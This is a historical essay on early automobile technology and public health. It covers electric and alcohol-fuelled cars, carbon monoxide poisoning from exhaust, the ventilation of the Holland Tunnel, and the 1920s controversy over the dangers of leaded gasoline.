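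The timing fits well. Makers chose their technology under the conditions of about 1900 and were committed to it by the 1910s, when a better grid no longer changed their minds. The claim that electric cars were about as good as gasoline cars for the money is weaker. Taalbi and Nielsen put the average range of an electric car in the 1910s at about 90 miles, whereas Ebert gives 25 to 30 miles between charges. They may have used figures from different sources. In 1910 the Baker company's chief engineer drove one of its cars 244.5 miles on a single charge, averaging less than 13 miles an hour, but most owners got only a fraction of that range. If the database relies on manufacturers' claims, it makes electric cars look better than buyers found them, and the grid would explain less of their failure than the model suggests.

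Even so, electric cars, which were cleaner, were on sale in 1900, and their defeat was not inevitable. But the people who could have changed the result mostly ran power companies, and they were thinking about whether charging cars would be profitable.

### Alcohol fuel

Another possibility was to keep the engine and change the fuel. An ordinary gasoline engine can run on alcohol with a modified carburettor, and farmers could make the fuel from crops or waste. McCarthy considers alcohol the early industry's best chance of switching to a renewable fuel.

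Price was the first obstacle to using alcohol as fuel. In 1904 alcohol fit for engines cost about 50 cents a gallon before tax in the United States, more than twice as much as gasoline. A federal tax raised the price of commercial alcohol to $2.50. Congress had imposed the tax in 1862 to pay for the Civil War and kept it to discourage drinking. An engine built for gasoline also needed 25 to 33 percent more alcohol than gasoline by volume to cover the same distance, so even without the tax, a mile on alcohol cost at least two and a half times as much as a mile on gasoline.

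Several industries, led by General Electric and the scientist Elihu Thomson, lobbied for repeal of the alcohol tax, and the oil and wood alcohol industries lobbied against it. President Theodore Roosevelt supported repeal as a way to punish the Standard Oil monopoly, whose methods the journalist Ida Tarbell had recently exposed. He signed the Free Alcohol Act in June 1906, and from January 1907 producers could sell alcohol tax-free if they made it undrinkable. Supporters had evidence that producers could make this alcohol for less than 20 cents a gallon.

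The price of alcohol fuel did not fall far enough. The "whiskey trust", which dominated distilling, set up a company to control the new market and saw no reason to cut prices quickly. Farmers' cooperatives lacked the money to compete, and there was no network for selling the fuel. Oil companies kept finding more oil, which discouraged others from investing heavily in alcohol.

A better engine could have made up for some of this. An engine squeezes its mixture of fuel and air before lighting it, and the harder the squeeze, the more work it gets from the same fuel. Gasoline began to knock when the pressure reached about 80 pounds per square inch, but alcohol could stand 200. In a textbook engine with no losses, the share of the heat that becomes work is

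1 − (p₁/p₂)^(2/7)

where p₁ is the pressure before compression, about 15 pounds per square inch, and p₂ is the pressure after it. This gives 38 percent at 80 pounds and 52 percent at 200. Real engines did worse at both pressures, but an improvement of more than a third would roughly cancel out the extra volume of alcohol and bring the two fuels level, gallon for gallon. Charles Lucke, a professor at Columbia University, was more hopeful. He concluded that in a high-compression engine alcohol could cost twice as much as gasoline and still be cheaper per mile.

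American manufacturers could not yet build that engine for a car. It had to survive unpaved roads on primitive springs, and with the metals and machine tools they had, an engine that strong was too heavy. They also had little reason to try. Flink describes a market in which demand far exceeded supply, and a firm that could already sell every gasoline car it built would have taken a large risk by building cars for a fuel that few shops stocked. Alcohol's resistance to knock came up again in the 1920s, when General Motors was looking for a way to prevent knock and chose lead.

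In McCarthy's account, supporters of the campaign for alcohol wanted cheaper fuel and a check on Standard Oil. None of the motives McCarthy describes was about exhaust.

### Where cleanliness ranked

Cleanliness was a selling point for some cars, nearly all of them electric. Ebert notes that makers first advertised electric cars to women as easy to start and clean to operate. Their advertisements showed elegantly dressed women at the controls, so "clean" probably meant mainly that the driver would not get oil on her clothes. In 1917 Rauch & Lang, an expensive Cleveland make, left cleanliness out when it described its car in *Life* magazine as "beautiful, simple, desirable, silent and safe".

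Buyers chose gasoline cars for reasons other than cleanliness. McCarthy says they wanted speed, power and adventure, with less and less inconvenience as the cars improved. Leonard's 1902 list, which has smell and noise at the bottom, fits this well. So does the fact that gasoline cars sold best while competitors were loudly complaining about their smell.

The choice was less careless than it looks, because the buyer got little of the benefit of clean exhaust. On an open road, a gasoline car left most of its smell behind for other people, but the driver of an electric car had to put up with the short range or a flat battery himself. Even if a buyer had paid more for an electric car to spare the pedestrians on his street, they would still have breathed the exhaust from his neighbours' gasoline cars.

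## When was exhaust gas known to be poisonous?

Doctors knew that carbon monoxide was a deadly poison before Benz applied for his patent. In March 1885, ten months earlier, an editorial in the *Boston Medical and Surgical Journal* objected to water gas, a cheap lighting gas that contained a lot of carbon monoxide. The editorial, which another journal reprinted as *The Dangers of Water Gas*, called carbon monoxide "of all gaseous poisons the most lethal" and admitted that the remark was trite.

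Early complaints about cars were mostly about smell and smoke, but carbon monoxide is odorless and invisible. Doctors already feared the gas, and by 1910 at the latest someone had noticed that the new engines produced it.

### How carbon monoxide kills

In the late 1840s, the French physiologist Claude Bernard used animal experiments to work out the main way carbon monoxide poisons the body. His *Two Memoirs on the Variation of Color in the Venous Blood*, which he read to the Academy of Sciences in 1858, explained that the gas pushes oxygen out of the red blood cells and takes its place. The cells keep circulating but no longer carry oxygen. Oxygen can slowly push the gas out again, which is why people often recover in fresh air, but Bernard thought this was impossible.

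Oxygen travels in the blood attached to haemoglobin, the red pigment. Carbon monoxide attaches to the same pigment about 240 times as strongly, according to *Carboxyhemoglobin (COHb)*, a medical review. If someone breathes the same air for long enough, the two gases divide the haemoglobin roughly like this:

haemoglobin holding CO ÷ haemoglobin holding O₂ ≈ 240 × (CO in the air ÷ O₂ in the air)

Air is 21 percent oxygen. If it contains one part of carbon monoxide in a thousand, the ratio of haemoglobin bound to carbon monoxide to haemoglobin bound to oxygen is 240 × 0.001 ÷ 0.21, or about 1.1, so carbon monoxide eventually binds to slightly more than half the haemoglobin.

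This agrees well with the British physiologist John Haldane's figures, which Alice Hamilton reported in *Carbon-Monoxide Poisoning* (1922), a bulletin for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. At one part of carbon monoxide in a thousand, a man at rest reaches 50 percent saturation in two and a half hours, and by then is confused and weak. A man doing physical work becomes unsteady within an hour, because he breathes faster. At two parts this takes half an hour. Three parts are fatal unless rescue comes fairly soon.

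### From headaches to deaths

*Carbon Monoxide Poisoning on a Motor Launch*, published in the British weekly *The Hospital* in December 1910, describes a death on a New Zealand fishing launch with a small benzine engine. A healthy man of about 20 crawled past the engine at eight in the evening to sleep in the bow. When the boat got home at half past eleven, the crew could not wake him. His face looked so natural in colour that the doctor first thought he was alive. A government chemist found carbon monoxide in about half of his blood's haemoglobin, and the engine was the only possible source. Men who looked after such engines told the inquiry that they often had headaches and dizziness.

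According to the same article, most poisonings by car fumes had happened while the victim was running the engine in a garage or other closed space. It gives no names or dates, but there must already have been several cases. Two years after Ford introduced the Model T, the doctor knew both the poison and its cause. His first advice was to adjust the fuel and air supply so that combustion was complete.

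Fieldner (1920) wrote in *Automobile Exhaust Gases in Vehicular Tunnels*, a report for the US Bureau of Mines, that it was not uncommon to read of a man found dead in his garage, generally on a cold morning after he had run the engine with the doors and windows shut. Some survivors never fully recovered. Hamilton retells a case, published in 1918, of a chemical engineer who lay unconscious in his garage for more than an hour and still had a poor memory fourteen months later. She suspected that American doctors had studied garage poisonings with unusual care because the victims were often educated men, including physicians.

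Hamilton was more interested in people who breathed small amounts every day. She had blood samples taken from 55 workers in Boston garages in January and February, when the doors were usually closed. A drop of diluted blood was added to tannic acid, and the sediment turned pinkish if the blood contained carbon monoxide and brown if it did not. Thirty-six tests were positive, 3 were doubtful and 16 were negative, and several of the men who did not clearly test positive had only just come indoors. All five men in one garage tested positive even though it had flexible tubes to carry the exhaust outside. Positive results were much rarer among typesetters, who worked beside gas flames.

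The tests show that the men were absorbing exhaust, but not that it did them lasting harm. Many had headaches, which they blamed on the gas. Hamilton wrote that the United States had no evidence on the effects of long exposure to small doses. She thought it natural to suppose, based on lead and other industrial poisons, that such exposure might be worse than a single severe gassing.

### Why the exhaust contained so much

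A carburettor mixes gasoline with air before the mixture enters the cylinders. A *rich* mixture has more gasoline than the air can burn. Suppose an engine gets 16 percent less air than it needs. With octane again standing in for gasoline, the reaction is approximately

2 C₈H₁₈ + 21 O₂ → 8 CO₂ + 8 CO + 18 H₂O

Air contains about 79 parts of nitrogen for every 21 parts of oxygen. With that nitrogen included and the water left out, carbon monoxide makes up 8 parts in 95, or about 8.4 percent, of the exhaust. Hamilton quotes an analysis, made some years before 1921, that found 9.3 percent.

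The driver was also wasting money, because burning those 8 parts of carbon monoxide to carbon dioxide would have released about a fifth of the fuel's total heat. But drivers could not see the loss, and a rich mixture made a cold engine easier to start and keep running. *Gasoline Losses Due to Incomplete Combustion in Motor Vehicles* (Zang, 1921), another Bureau of Mines report, said it was well known that the carbon monoxide could range from practically nothing to 12 or 13 percent, depending on carburettor adjustment and other conditions.

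### A car in a closed garage

A one-car garage 6 metres long, 3 metres wide and 2.5 metres high holds 45 cubic metres of air. A Model T's 2.9-litre engine, idling at 500 revolutions a minute with the throttle nearly closed, would put out very roughly 0.3 cubic metres of exhaust a minute, measured at room temperature. The Bureau of Mines paper *The Treatment of Carbon Monoxide Poisoning* gives 5 to 7 percent as the usual share of carbon monoxide in exhaust. At 7 percent, the engine would add 0.021 cubic metres of the gas to the garage every minute.

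If *E* is that rate, *V* the volume of the garage and *Q* the fresh air that leaks in each minute, the concentration after *t* minutes is

c = (E ÷ Q) × (1 − e^(−Qt/V))

In an airtight garage this becomes simply *Et* ÷ *V*. The results, in parts per 10,000, are:

| Minutes | Airtight garage | Leaks replace the air once an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 23 | 22 |
| 10 | 47 | 43 |
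| 15 | 70 | 62 |

In both cases, the air reaches Haldane's fatal level, 30 parts per 10,000, in under seven minutes. Gaps around the door make little difference. The actual rise could be slower with a well-adjusted engine or faster with a very rich fuel mixture. *Poisonous Gases from Autos*, an old newspaper item, reports that the Bureau of Mines tried the experiment and found the air in a small garage extremely dangerous after 15 minutes.

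A large building only delays the build-up of carbon monoxide. Commercial Motor's *Beware of Carbon Monoxide* (1938) described a hypothetical 3-litre engine running fast in a sealed garage of 2,000 cubic metres, with exhaust containing 10 percent carbon monoxide. By the magazine's figures, the gas would reach 43 parts per 10,000 of the garage's air in about 29 minutes.

### The Holland Tunnel tests

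In 1919 the bridge and tunnel commissions of New York and New Jersey began planning a road tunnel under the Hudson River. It would have two tubes, each about 8,500 feet long. *The Holland Tunnel* (Singstad, 1926) gives the design capacity of each tube as 1,900 vehicles an hour. Ole Singstad, one of the engineers, and his colleagues assumed that every vehicle would burn gasoline. They searched for data on exhaust but, by Zang's account, found very little about ordinary cars on the road, so the commissions took the problem to the Bureau of Mines.

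Clifford Holland, the chief engineer, needed to know how much exhaust the traffic would produce, how much air would make it harmless, and how much power it would take to move that air. To measure the exhaust, the Bureau road-tested 101 cars and trucks in Pittsburgh. Fieldner and Paul (1921), in *Bureau Of Mines Experimental Tunnel For Studying The Removal Of Automotive Exhaust*, explain that the testers took the vehicles straight from service without adjusting them. Tuned engines would have made the tunnel look safer than it was. The tests also showed that drivers generally used richer fuel mixtures than they needed.

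To study the effect on people, researchers at the Bureau's station at Yale University breathed air containing 1 to 10 parts of carbon monoxide per 10,000, then repeated the tests on Yale medical students, according to *Preventing carbon monoxide poisoning in the Hudson River Tunnel in 1921* (2021). The engineers adopted a limit of 4 parts per 10,000. The Yale team meant its standard for brief exposures, such as a drive through a tunnel.

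To meet the limit of 4 parts per 10,000, exhaust with 7 percent carbon monoxide must be diluted with about 175 times its own volume of fresh air. The garage in the example above would need all its air replaced more than once a minute. To find out how well fans could clear the air, a team at the University of Illinois built a model tunnel as long as a football field in early 1921, according to the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2018). The Bureau built another in its experimental coal mine at Bruceton, near Pittsburgh, where researchers measured the carbon monoxide in student volunteers' blood, according to WTTW, a Chicago broadcaster.

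Fans push fresh air through a duct under the road and into the tunnel along its whole length, and other fans draw the used air out through the ceiling. The engineers decided against blowing air in at one end and out at the other because exhaust gas would have built up along the way. The 84 fans can replace all the air in about 90 seconds. The tunnel opened in November 1927.

In 1924, a traffic jam in Pittsburgh's new Liberty Tunnels let exhaust build up until twelve people had to go to hospital. Fieldner had written in his 1920 report that ventilation would be a serious matter in a tunnel then under construction through the city's South Hills, evidently this one.

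### The street

Yandell Henderson, the professor of applied physiology who led the Yale work, thought exhaust was dangerous outside tunnels too. In August 1923 he and his colleague Howard Haggard published a paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* on the health hazard from exhaust in city streets, garages and repair shops. Henderson had experimented on Fifth Avenue in New York and other crowded roads. According to a May 1924 report on this work in *Time* magazine, reproduced on the web page *Yandell Henderson* (2025), he proved that carbon monoxide harms people even in amounts too small to make them collapse.

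His partial solution was to turn the exhaust pipe upwards, so that it discharged seven or eight feet above the road. *Time* wrongly explained that carbon monoxide is heavier than air and stays near the ground, when it is slightly lighter. The idea was still sensible, because hot exhaust tends to rise, and gas released overhead mixes with more air before anyone breathes it. But a vertical pipe would not have reduced the total amount of carbon monoxide or saved anyone in a closed garage.

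Henderson repeated his warning in the *British Medical Journal* in 1926. A *Manchester Guardian* writer, whose article appears in *Motor Exhaust Dangers*, agreed with him that exhaust, though invisible, was much more dangerous than chimney smoke.

American officials worried much more about exhaust in garages than in streets. In 1924 the Surgeon General warned car owners to open the garage windows before running an engine for even a few minutes, as *Echoes of the Month* (1924) reported after a death in Baltimore. Bloomfield and Isbell's *Carbon monoxid. Problem of automobile exhaust gas in streets and repair shops* (1928) surveyed 14 large cities for the US Public Health Service. According to Shannon News' *Exhaust Gas Risks* (1928), 141 street samples from the busiest hours averaged 0.8 parts of carbon monoxide per 10,000, a fifth of the tunnel limit, and only a covered passageway reached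 2 parts. The newspaper called the public's fear of street exhaust "a wave of hysteria" and concluded that there was no real hazard outdoors. That August an American Chemical Society committee also found "no alarming condition" in the streets, according to *This Day in History*.

The measurements were reassuring about sudden collapse, but less so about the effects of long exposure. A traffic policeman breathed street air for his whole working day, far longer than the minutes a driver spent in the tunnel. The haemoglobin formula implies that breathing 0.8 parts per 10,000 for long enough would reduce his blood's capacity to carry oxygen by about 8 percent. Peak-hour samples overstate his average exposure, but Hamilton had pointed out seven years earlier that nobody in America had studied the effects of small doses over months and years. The current US limit for outdoor air is 0.35 parts per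 10,000 averaged over an hour, less than half of what the survey found at busy times.

The motor trade's response was modest. Miller Reese Hutchison, the inventor of the Klaxon horn, promoted a gasoline additive that was supposed to remove most of the carbon monoxide from exhaust. A small dose of additive probably could not have supplied the oxygen missing from a rich mixture. The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors half owned, helped the Bureau of Mines test whether its fuel changed the carbon monoxide in exhaust. *Carbon Monoxide From Automobiles Using Ethyl Gasoline* (Yant, 1929) gave public interest in air pollution from cars as one reason for the tests.

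Ventilating the tunnel was easier to organise than cleaning up the street. The two commissions were responsible for everyone inside the tunnel, could calculate how much air it needed, and could include the fans in the cost of construction. Above ground, many people assumed that the wind would carry the exhaust away harmlessly. To reduce carbon monoxide on Fifth Avenue, the city would have had to get thousands of owners to adjust their carburettors or alter their exhaust pipes, and by 1928 a federal survey suggested that this was unnecessary.

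## Did the developers of leaded gasoline know that lead was dangerous?

In the early 1920s General Motors asked Yandell Henderson, whose team at Yale did the human experiments for the Holland Tunnel, to study tetraethyl lead, a new gasoline additive. According to *Ethyl*, a history of the additive (Kovarik, 2005), he refused because he wanted more freedom than the company's terms allowed.

Doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison, although Mokyr's remark that lead additives "eventually were found to be highly toxic" suggests that people learned of the danger only after using them for some time. Scientists warned General Motors about the additive before the company sold any, and one of the additive's inventors had lead poisoning in the year it went on sale. But nobody had yet measured how much lead the exhaust would put into street air, or how that amount would affect people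 who breathed it.

### How lead stops an engine knocking

Knock limited how much a gasoline engine could compress its mixture of fuel and air, and so how much work it could get from the fuel. Normally, a flame spreads outwards from the spark plug, heating and compressing the mixture ahead of it. If that mixture gets hot enough, it burns almost instantly, with an audible knock. Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors, said that fuel burns sixty or seventy times faster than normal when this happens, and much of its heat goes into the cylinder walls. Hot walls make the next knock more likely.

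This account from Kettering appears in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). His assistant Thomas Midgley, who later developed the first CFC refrigerants, had begun looking for a cure for engine knock in 1916. Kettering guessed that a red dye might help the fuel absorb heat. According to Kovarik's *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (1994), the laboratory had no dye on hand, so they tried iodine. It reduced the knock, although the colour turned out to be irrelevant.

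Iodine was too expensive and corrosive to sell. Aniline, a coal-tar chemical, also worked, but it was in short supply. The researchers went through the chemical elements systematically, found that heavy ones tended to work best, and tried lead "almost as a last resort". On 9 December 1921 they tested tetraethyl lead, an oily liquid that dissolves in gasoline. One part in 1,300 was enough, compared with 3 percent for iodine.

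Kettering admitted in 1925 that he did not really know what happened inside the cylinder. Chemists later found that tetraethyl lead breaks up in the heat and forms fine particles of lead oxide. These interrupt the chain of reactions that would otherwise ignite the unburned mixture too early.

The lead oxide also stuck to the spark plugs. To prevent this, Midgley's team added a bromine compound, which turned the lead into lead bromide. Kettering explained that lead bromide "passes out of the motor" instead of sticking to the engine. The developers knew that lead would come out of the exhaust pipe because they had designed the fuel to make this happen.

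### Warnings in 1922

Lead was already among the best-known industrial poisons. In 1786 Benjamin Franklin wrote about the harm it did to printers and others, and remarked on how long people can know a useful truth before acting on it. Alice Hamilton became known for a survey of industrial disease in Illinois that found more than 500 cases of lead poisoning. Doctors also knew that lead builds up in the body. The bones store much of it, so small daily doses can add up to a harmful amount.

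In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the Assistant Surgeon General that tetraethyl lead was "a serious menace to the public health". *A 'Gift of God'?*, a 1985 article by the historians Rosner and Markowitz, quotes his letter from the government archives. Clark reported that making the compound had already caused several very serious cases of lead poisoning. He also thought the lead dust would very probably stay near the ground on busy roads.

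The Assistant Surgeon General wanted experiments, but the official whose division would have done them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it was dangerous. He suggested relying on the industry for data.

In December the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the chairman of DuPont, the chemical company that was to make the additive, whether anyone had considered public health. Midgley replied that the question had received "very serious consideration", although "no actual experimental data has been taken". Even so, he expected the average street to have too little lead to detect.

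Other scientists wrote to Midgley and Kettering directly. Kovarik lists Henderson, Robert Wilson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Reid Hunt of Harvard, and a chemist named Kraus, who had worked with tetraethyl lead for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison".

The fuel went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, on 1 February 1923 under the name "Ethyl", which did not mention lead. The next month Midgley calculated that the company could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and make about $36 million a year. That year he took a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning.

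By the first day of sale, the developers knew that the concentrated liquid could poison the people who made it, but they knew less about the danger to the public. Clark had told the government what kind of harm to expect and how it would happen, and Cumming had asked the company about it. Midgley's own letter shows that his answer about the street was a guess.

### Deaths in three factories

Tetraethyl lead is more dangerous to handle than ordinary lead because it evaporates and passes through the skin. It also damages the brain. At DuPont's factory in Deepwater, New Jersey, so many men snatched at imaginary insects that workers called the place "the House of the Butterflies". The *New York Times* counted more than 300 cases of poisoning there in two years.

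The developers did not anticipate all of this. Midgley said in 1925 that they had at first watched their men for the usual signs of lead poisoning, which appeared only when a man was already seriously ill. This believable mistake may excuse the first cases, but it cannot excuse what happened at Bayway, New Jersey, where Standard Oil opened a third factory in late summer 1924, after men had already died at the other two. DuPont engineers visited in September and judged the safety precautions "grossly inadequate", according to a confidential company history that Kovarik quotes.

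Of the 49 workers in the Bayway section, five died in the last days of October 1924 and 35 more fell ill. Some became so violent that they had to be put in straitjackets. The father of one of the dead said the company's doctors had told his son that the work would not hurt him. A county prosecutor was satisfied that many of the men had not known the danger.

Historians give different numbers of deaths. The lower figures in this table come from Rosner and Markowitz, and the higher ones come from Kovarik's 2005 article.

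| Factory | Lower count | Higher count |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors, Dayton | 2 | 2 or more |
| DuPont, Deepwater | 4 | 10 |
| Standard Oil, Bayway | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 11 | 19 or more |

In May 1925 Henderson put the total at between 11 and 15. Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* gives at least 17. Most of the disagreement is about Deepwater, where the *Times* found that DuPont had a good deal of control over the local hospital. A local editor told the newspaper that the company suppressed news about the lead plant.

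At a press conference on 30 October, about a year after his own lead poisoning, Midgley blamed the workers for ignoring instructions. He poured tetraethyl lead over his hands, dried them on a handkerchief, and told reporters that he could do this every day without risk.

The next day the Bureau of Mines released a study that found the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". General Motors had paid for the work under a September 1923 contract that forbade the usual progress reports to the press. By August 1924 its new subsidiary, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, had obtained the right to approve the findings before publication. Bureau officials avoided the word "lead" in their letters in case newspapers obtained them. Hamilton and other scientists criticised the experiments, in which the Bureau had exposed animals to exhaust in a well-ventilated chamber. New York City,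 Philadelphia and several states banned the fuel anyway.

Some defenders of leaded gasoline had private doubts. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who studied the additive for the Ethyl Corporation, wrote to the Bureau that he was "convinced that there is some hazard", and asked it to keep his remarks confidential. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, wrote an unsigned editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* about the fuel's "complete safety" while consulting for the corporation. In a private letter, he agreed that lead did not belong in the human body but feared that applying that rule strictly would stop progress.

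### The conference of May 1925

The Ethyl corporation stopped distributing the additive on 5 May 1925. On 20 May, Cumming gathered about a hundred people from industry, medicine, government and the unions in Washington. He told them that no federal law would let him restrict the fuel, even if they found it dangerous. Henderson pointed out that Cumming would have had such powers if gasoline had been a food.

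Kettering, speaking for the industry, said Americans would burn 12 billion gallons of gasoline that year and 15 billion the next. A fuel that did not knock, he said, would allow engines to be at least 50 percent more efficient. Frank Howard of Standard Oil called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. He said the company could not justify giving it up because of fears, only because of proof. W. F. Harrington of DuPont admitted that men had died in both of the company's processes but insisted that the improved plant was safe.

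Several other speakers supported them. A naval officer had recently flown for ten hours with leaded exhaust blowing in his face and felt no ill effects. Francis Patterson, a health official from Pennsylvania, asked why anyone should single out gasoline when lead was also in paint and batteries. He expected that street cleaners would flush the lead into the sewers and that it would settle harmlessly at the bottom of the Hudson and East Rivers.

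Henderson estimated how much lead people would breathe in busy New York streets, where he and his colleagues had measured about one part of carbon monoxide in 10,000 parts of air. From the composition of the fuel and the exhaust, he calculated that each litre of carbon monoxide would come with about 1.4 milligrams of lead. A person who spent ten hours in the street would breathe 4,000 to 5,000 litres of air, containing a little under half a litre of carbon monoxide and therefore more than half a milligram of lead. This was worryingly close to the one milligram a day that a toxicologist named Kobert had estimated would almost certainly cause lead poisoning eventually, although Henderson's figure was an upper limit because it assumed that all the lead left the car.

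Joseph Aub, a lead specialist at Harvard, multiplied the amount of lead in a gallon of leaded gasoline by the following year's expected sales and got 50,000 tons of lead a year. His arithmetic was about right. Each gallon contained three cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead, which hold about 3.2 grams of lead, so 15 billion gallons would contain 48,000 metric tons, or about 53,000 American tons. Aub was not certain that this would poison anyone, but he thought that "it must first be proved that it is not poisonous".

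Hamilton argued that supervision might work in a factory, but "how are you going to control the whole country?" She asked the chemists to find something else. She said that during the war, a solvent used to coat British fighter planes had made 92 workers ill and killed 12, and the government had replaced the solvent even though it badly needed the planes.

David Edsall, dean of Harvard's school of public health, thought factories could be made reasonably safe. He was more worried about garages and exhaust, because lead dust would collect and nobody could supervise everyone who breathed it. He considered the hazard proven, but thought its size could be learned only by observing large numbers of people for a long time in places where everyone used the fuel.

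That remark shows that the two sides disagreed mainly about whether to sell the fuel before anyone knew how much harm the exhaust did. Most of them accepted that only long experience would settle that question. The industry wanted to sell the fuel in the meantime, and Aub wanted to keep it off the market.

### The study of 252 men

The conference asked for a committee of seven experts to report by 1 January 1926 if possible. It wanted the work paid for with public money rather than industry funds, which was a gain for the critics who had objected to General Motors paying for the previous study. The deadline left only about seven months, so the Public Health Service looked for people who had already used leaded gasoline for a long time. It found them in Dayton and Cincinnati, where sales had begun early.

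Doctors examined 252 men for the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926). Of these, 77 drove cars that ran on leaded gasoline, and 57 handled it in garages, filling stations and tank trucks. The comparison group was 36 drivers and 21 garage and filling station workers who used ordinary gasoline. The other 61 men worked in factories with a known lead dust hazard and were included to check that the tests could detect lead.

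The doctors looked for damaged, speckled red blood cells and measured the strength of the wrists and fingers, which lead can paralyse. Clark, who had warned the government in 1922, directed the chemical analysis of lead in the men's faeces. Others measured the dust in the garages.

The committee found some damaged blood cells and a slight buildup of lead, but not the usual outward signs of poisoning. It concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline" if proper regulations controlled its distribution and use. In January 1926 a second conference, which Hamilton attended, adopted the report unanimously.

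With such a small sample, the study could not rule out even fairly common harm. If a fraction *p* of exposed people develop lead poisoning, the chance of finding none among 134 exposed men is

(1 − p)¹³⁴

The chance of finding no cases falls to 5 percent when *p* is 0.022. So even if none of the men had lead poisoning, the true rate could plausibly have been one in 45. Millions of Americans drove, and that rate would have meant about 22,000 cases for every million of them.

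The choice of subjects was a bigger problem. The study left out women and children, and nearly all the men in it were still well enough to work, so it probably missed anyone who had fallen ill and left his job. The comparison drivers also lived in Dayton and breathed exhaust from other people's leaded gasoline, so the study could show whether men who used the fuel were worse off than those drivers, but not whether it was harming both groups.

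The committee knew its evidence was limited. It warned that if leaded gasoline became widespread, conditions might become very different from those it had studied, and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic disease. It said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it. No publicly funded investigation followed. The Ethyl Corporation took over the research and gave it to its own medical adviser, Robert Kehoe.

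### Kehoe's rule and Patterson's measurements

Kehoe, a physiologist at the University of Cincinnati, had said at the 1925 conference that if anyone showed leaded gasoline was an actual danger to the public, the company would stop selling it "from that moment". Until then, he said, nobody should throw away such a useful material on the basis of opinions. This put the burden of proof on the critics. Henderson, by contrast, wrote in a private letter that nobody should introduce a substance like tetraethyl lead until someone had proved it harmless.

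Kehoe's rule seems fair only if people are looking for the harm. For about forty years his laboratory did most of the research on lead, and the industry paid for it. In November 1953 a group of Los Angeles doctors asked the laboratory what it knew about lead in the city's air. A staff member replied that he knew of no studies his colleagues had done of the air there, and sent blood and urine results from a few workers who handled the additive. Pottenger (1953), the group's chairman, wrote back that cars in the area were reportedly emitting 10 to 12 tons of lead a day. His group had no evidence of serious harm, but wanted to know whether the amounts at street level were toxic.

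Kehoe believed that some lead in the body was natural and that the body could get rid of it. He also believed that lead did no harm below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below it. He put the threshold for adults at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood, based partly on experiments in which volunteers ate or breathed measured doses for months or years.

Kehoe had some early evidence for his belief that lead occurs naturally in the body. In 1925 he tested men in Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had ever sold leaded gasoline, and found lead in every sample he had analysed except one of urine. One of Henderson's colleagues blamed leaded gasoline, which could not have been the source in Columbus. Aub and Edsall, who rarely found lead in ordinary people, suspected errors in the analysis. Kehoe had already made a similar mistake. His untreated guinea pigs contained as much lead as the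 treated ones because he had kept them near returned cans of the additive, and he admitted that the dust had spoiled the experiment. But he took the lead in the Columbus men to be normal.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, became interested in lead pollution while measuring lead in meteorites to find the age of the Earth. His results were useless until he discovered that lead from the laboratory air, the water, his clothes and his hair was getting into the samples. He built a much cleaner laboratory, and realised that earlier scientists had mistaken contamination for the natural level of lead.

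In 1965 Patterson published his conclusion that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe had shown that lead was typical in people from an industrial country. Patterson argued that this did not show the lead was natural, because all of those people had absorbed it from paint, pipes, food cans and fuel. Later measurements of polar ice and sea sediments provided the pre-industrial standard he needed, with far less lead in the older layers than in the recent ones.

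Kehoe reviewed Patterson's article before publication. He called it "an example of how wrong one can be", but recommended that the journal print it so that others could demolish it. Both men testified to the Senate in 1966. Patterson lost research funding over his stand and nearly lost his job.

Patterson showed that ordinary lead levels were not natural, but this did not prove that they made anyone ill. Much of the evidence for that came in the 1970s. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, and his colleagues collected baby teeth, which keep a record of past exposure, from about 2,500 schoolchildren. Children with more lead in their teeth did worse at school, even after the researchers allowed for differences in social class. According to *Lead Poisoning in Historical Perspective* (2000), a medical review, harm without obvious symptoms was generally recognised only in the second half of the twentieth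 century. But Edsall had already told the conference in 1925 that for every person with recognisable lead poisoning, many more had vague ill health that doctors were likely to overlook.

Measurements also showed that both early estimates of lead in street air were wrong. In 1925 Reid Hunt, a member of the committee, made what he called a very tentative estimate of 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre, according to Kovarik. Hunt had earlier warned General Motors about the additive, but his estimate relied on a test by the Ethyl corporation that suggested most of the lead stayed in the engine. That was hard to reconcile with Kettering's account of how the bromine carried the lead out. Henderson's figure of half a milligram in ten hours equals 100 to 125 micrograms per cubic metre. In 1961 the Public Health Service found between 1.4 and 25 micrograms in three American cities, so Henderson's figure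 was at least four times too high and Hunt's was at least 70 times too low.

### Was there another way to stop knock?

Midgley told the American Chemical Society in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that could prevent knock, although he knew of others. He had patented a blend of alcohol and gasoline in 1920, according to a *Timeline* of leaded gasoline and its alternatives. In 1922 he wrote that alcohol and benzene were known to reduce knock, and in a memo that year he called alcohol "the fuel of the future". Standard Oil was selling a benzene blend around Baltimore and Washington, and in September 1925 Howard wrote to Kettering that such blends were equal or superior to leaded gasoline in preventing knock.

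Kettering was more careful at the conference. He acknowledged that alcohols and benzene-like compounds stopped knock, but said that his team could not get the same result with "the great volume" of ordinary gasoline. This can be read as a claim about supply, which was a real difficulty. Gasoline needed 10 to 20 percent alcohol to match the effect of lead. At 10 percent, the 12 billion gallons that Americans burned in 1925 would have required 1.2 billion gallons of alcohol. A bushel of corn yields roughly 2.5 gallons, so distillers would have needed about 480 million bushels, roughly a fifth of the country's corn crop.

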